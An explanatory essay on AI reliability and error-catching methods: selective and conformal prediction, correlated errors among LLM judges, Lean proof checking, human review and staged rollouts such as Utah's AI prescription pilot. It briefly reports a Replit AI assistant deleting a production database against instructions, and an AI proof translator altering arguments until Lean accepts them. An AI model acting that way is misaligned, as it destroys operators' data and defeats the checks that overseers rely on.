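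On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

These failures show why an average isn't enough to decide where a system may operate, though they don't contradict the crash figures, which cover a different kind of event and an earlier period. A fleet's cars share much of their software, so a situation that confuses one car can confuse others on the same day. Human drivers make more mistakes that injure people, but they don't all share one set of weaknesses. Even 270 million miles of driving gives limited evidence about rare accidents. If some type of accident had never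 happened over that distance, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to about one per 90 million miles.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both asked questions and ordered tests to reach a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

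The advantage is large in both sets, though it shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33 on the more typical cases. It might shrink further on routine cases. A simulation also can't show how patients would have fared. Accuracy counts every wrong diagnosis equally, whether it would have led to a harmless extra test or sent a patient home with an untreated heart attack. A hospital choosing between the two would need to know which illnesses each one misses.

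### Costly and unexpected failures

Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, and each mistake costs $1 to fix. Another agent makes a mistake in only 0.1% of tasks, but each mistake costs $10,000 to fix. The second agent makes mistakes a hundred times less often, but they cost an average of $10 per task, compared with 10 cents for the first.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a serious failure in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In an accuracy score, that would count as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

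Rabanser and colleagues' safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. This is better than counting failures, but it makes the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest. An early spam filter study treated a deleted legitimate message as 999 times as bad as a missed spam message. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

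Predictable failures do less damage because people can prepare for them. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and a reviewer has time to check only the 100 tasks on which it reported the lowest confidence. The reviewer finds every mistake if those are the tasks the agent got wrong, but only about ten if its confidence is unrelated to its success. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study had a discrimination score of 0.54, which is much closer to the second case.

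How much errors matter depends on whether anyone checks the work before it takes effect. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this with making coding assistants popular despite their mistakes. When an agent issues refunds or changes a database unattended, each mistake takes effect immediately. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten could therefore be useful to the programmer but unfit to work on the database alone.

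## How remaining errors are caught

Every method of catching a model's errors needs something besides the model's answer, such as labelled cases, a second opinion, a formal statement or a person's time. The guarantees a method can provide and the way it fails both depend on what else it uses.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score below a threshold. If the operator knows how much harm an error would do, that determines the threshold. Otherwise, the operator can use labelled cases to measure how the error rate changes as the system withholds more answers.

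Suppose two systems each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. The first tends to be less confident when it is wrong, while the second's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

| Share answered | Error rate, informative confidence | Error rate, uninformative confidence | Right answers the first system withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 70% | 2% | 10% | 214 |
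| 50% | 1% | 10% | 405 |

Withholding the first 100 answers is worthwhile for the first system, because it avoids 55 errors and loses only 45 right answers. Reducing the share of questions it answers from 70% to 50% is much less worthwhile, because it loses another 191 right answers to avoid 9 errors. Withholding answers doesn't help the second system at any threshold, because the answers it still gives are wrong as often as before.

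Withholding low-confidence answers helps only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, and Rabanser and colleagues measure it separately as discrimination.

Even when a model's confidence is informative, rejecting low-confidence answers misses the errors it makes confidently. In a small exploratory test on graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models. Average confidence in these answers was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so rejecting answers below 0.75 would not have caught a typical one.

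### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a model that assigns probabilities to labels, a common version works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
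3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, return every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past patients and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every illness with a probability of at least 0.15:

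| Patient | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | flu |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | flu, cold |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | flu, cold, pneumonia |

If Y is the correct label and C(X) is the set for input X, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof is short. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The set contains the right illness whenever the new score is in one of the lowest 90 positions, which has a probability of 90%.

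The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets may be useless. A model that gives each of the three illnesses a probability of one third will put all three in every set.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If one patient in twenty is unusual, the sets can contain the right illness for 94% of routine patients and only 14% of unusual ones and still reach 90% overall. An operator who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, given enough labelled cases.

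The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the cases where the set contains a single label. A system that combines the two methods by answering only in those cases can therefore be wrong in more than 10% of its answers. The guarantee allows about 100 misses in 1,000 cases. If 600 cases have a single label and all the misses fall among them, 17% of those answers are wrong.

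Distribution shift breaks the guarantee, because a new case no longer has an equal chance of taking each position in the ranking. Suppose that 30% of new patients, instead of 10%, would score above 0.85. The sets then contain the right illness only 70% of the time, and the procedure gives no warning. If patients arrive with a fourth illness that the model has no label for, no set can contain it. The operator needs newly labelled cases to notice either problem. Free text raises a similar difficulty because nobody can list all the possible answers, and a set built from a model's sampled answers can't include a right answer that the model never produced.

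### Voting and shared errors

If three systems are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right with a probability of

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Majority voting needs no labels. If three systems are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. The gain is smaller when the systems share errors. If all three get the same 5% of questions wrong and make the rest of their errors independently, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and adding more systems with the same weakness cannot raise that above 95%.

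Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both give the right answer will agree even if the key marks it wrong.

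Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

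The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, whereas judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Voting is still useful, because the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time and finding the best one takes labelled data. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

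*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't pick out a lone correct model.

A perfect method of choosing among those 15 models would still be wrong on the remaining 1.6%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies this limit in 67 models. The share of questions that every model got wrong was above zero for open-ended mathematics and programming, but close to zero for multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few options. Correlations between pairs of models underestimated this share by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so they don't reliably predict how often every model will fail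 at once.

Often only two models are involved, one producing answers and the other checking them. The dangerous case is a false claim that both accept, because then nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express its probability in terms of the shares of false claims that the two models accept, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

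$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the chance that both accept the same false claim is 0.5% when their errors are independent, and 5% when the weaker model shares every error of the better one.

A common precaution is to use a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of classifier, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would lower the share of false claims accepted by both from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the experiment, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they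 came from the same family.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Suppose someone asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If both models contradict themselves this way on the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least 6 errors. But if both consistently answer that 61 is larger, this check can't detect the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that two models accept by how likely they are to be shared errors. It ranked a random shared error above a random true claim 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% on unfamiliar data.

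### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an exact check can replace another reviewer's judgment. A proof assistant such as Lean takes a statement and a proof written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement is true as written, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

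Exact checking now works on a very large scale. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This version is about 43.1 million lines long.

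In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and prove it a different way.

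The main remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

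People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4 and the other numbers to positive ones, Lean would accept a proof of a special case that mathematicians have known since Fermat's time.

To be sure what the theorem on the classification of finite simple groups means, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger behind Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. The proof is itself strong evidence that these definitions are right, because if one had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But if a definition made the list too long, the theorem would still be true and a proof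 could pass despite the error.

Lean code can also accompany a paper without proving its main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code did not even state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes how an AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The Lean code then proves the statement it contains, but doesn't show that the written proof was right.

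Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because its kernel was missing a check. de Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers released a fix one hour after someone traced the problem to the kernel. A week-old version of a separately written checker had also accepted the false proof because of a different bug.

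Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including one called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) therefore recommends running it alongside a version written in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

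Software tests give much weaker assurance than a proof. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A programmer might run a million random tests instead. If the function passes them all, a failure rate above about 3 in a million is implausible for inputs of that kind, but a function that fails on only one pair of numbers would almost certainly pass too.

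A proof about a program covers every input, but only for the properties written in the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Tests remain useful because they run the actual compiled program and may reveal that the specification left something out.

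### Human review

A person can notice that an answer is wrong in a way that no one thought to specify. But reviewers miss errors too, so review doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. The errors in the classification of finite simple groups were in published articles. According to Xena, a sign error also led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code. These cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors.

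Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, wrongly rejects 5% of right answers and spends three minutes on each answer. Reviewing 1,000 answers takes 50 hours:

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 63 |

As the system improves, each error takes more work to catch, and most of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. The table also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert, which is hard when nearly every answer is right. People may also accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which is known as automation bias.

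If checking one answer costs c, the system's error rate is ε, the reviewer catches a fraction d of errors, and each caught error would have cost L, then review pays for itself when

$$c < \varepsilon\, d\, L$$

leaving aside the cost of rejecting right answers. At $5 per check, an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, an error has to cost more than $625. Reviewing every film recommendation would be a waste of money by this measure, but reviewing every large bank transfer might not be.

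Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A reader can look up a quotation in minutes, but may need days to check a long calculation. The reviewer also needs enough material to check the work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI systems that carry out research and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer who has only the finished paper can judge whether it is plausible, but may not be able to tell whether the experiment happened as described.

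A person may also be a better second reader than another model, because people's mistakes overlap less. On the three sets of sentences Kohli used, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

When reviewers don't have time to check every answer, an operator can send them the ones the system was least confident about, plus a random sample of the rest. Sampling a tenth of the rest catches only about a tenth of the errors there, so the sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate among answers the system was more confident about.

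### Limiting what a mistake can do

Some errors will get past every check, so operators also limit how much harm one error can do. For example, a spam filter can move messages to a junk folder instead of deleting them, and an agent can edit a copy of a database so that someone can inspect the changes before they reach the original. Spending limits and delays on large payments also keep mistakes small or reversible.

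Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, releasing the system to a million users at once would harm about 1,000 of them. A first release to 10,000 users would harm about ten and almost certainly reveal the problem. It would probably not reveal a fault that harms one user in 100,000, because such a fault has only about a 10% chance of affecting anyone in the first group.

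A pilot in Utah applies both ideas to medicine. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the company Nolla Health may use an AI system to prescribe acne treatments, with physician review in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
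| First | 100 | approves every prescription before it goes out |
| Second | 500 | checks prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| Third | later patients | checks a sample each week |

The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, so even its worst choice is one that physicians have approved for some patients. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot lasts one year. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its proposal and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm that the system's output causes.

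The first stage can rule out only a fairly high error rate. If physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%. With 500, the bound would be 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but this doesn't measure correctness, because clinicians can reasonably prefer a different cream or agree with a bad choice.

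In Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Finding no errors in those 250 would put the error rate for that class below about 1.2%. Checking each class separately keeps good results with one kind of drug from hiding bad results with another.

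From the second stage of the acne pilot on, a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has begun treatment. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream, so a mistake found late usually does limited harm. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug whose first dose can cause serious harm.
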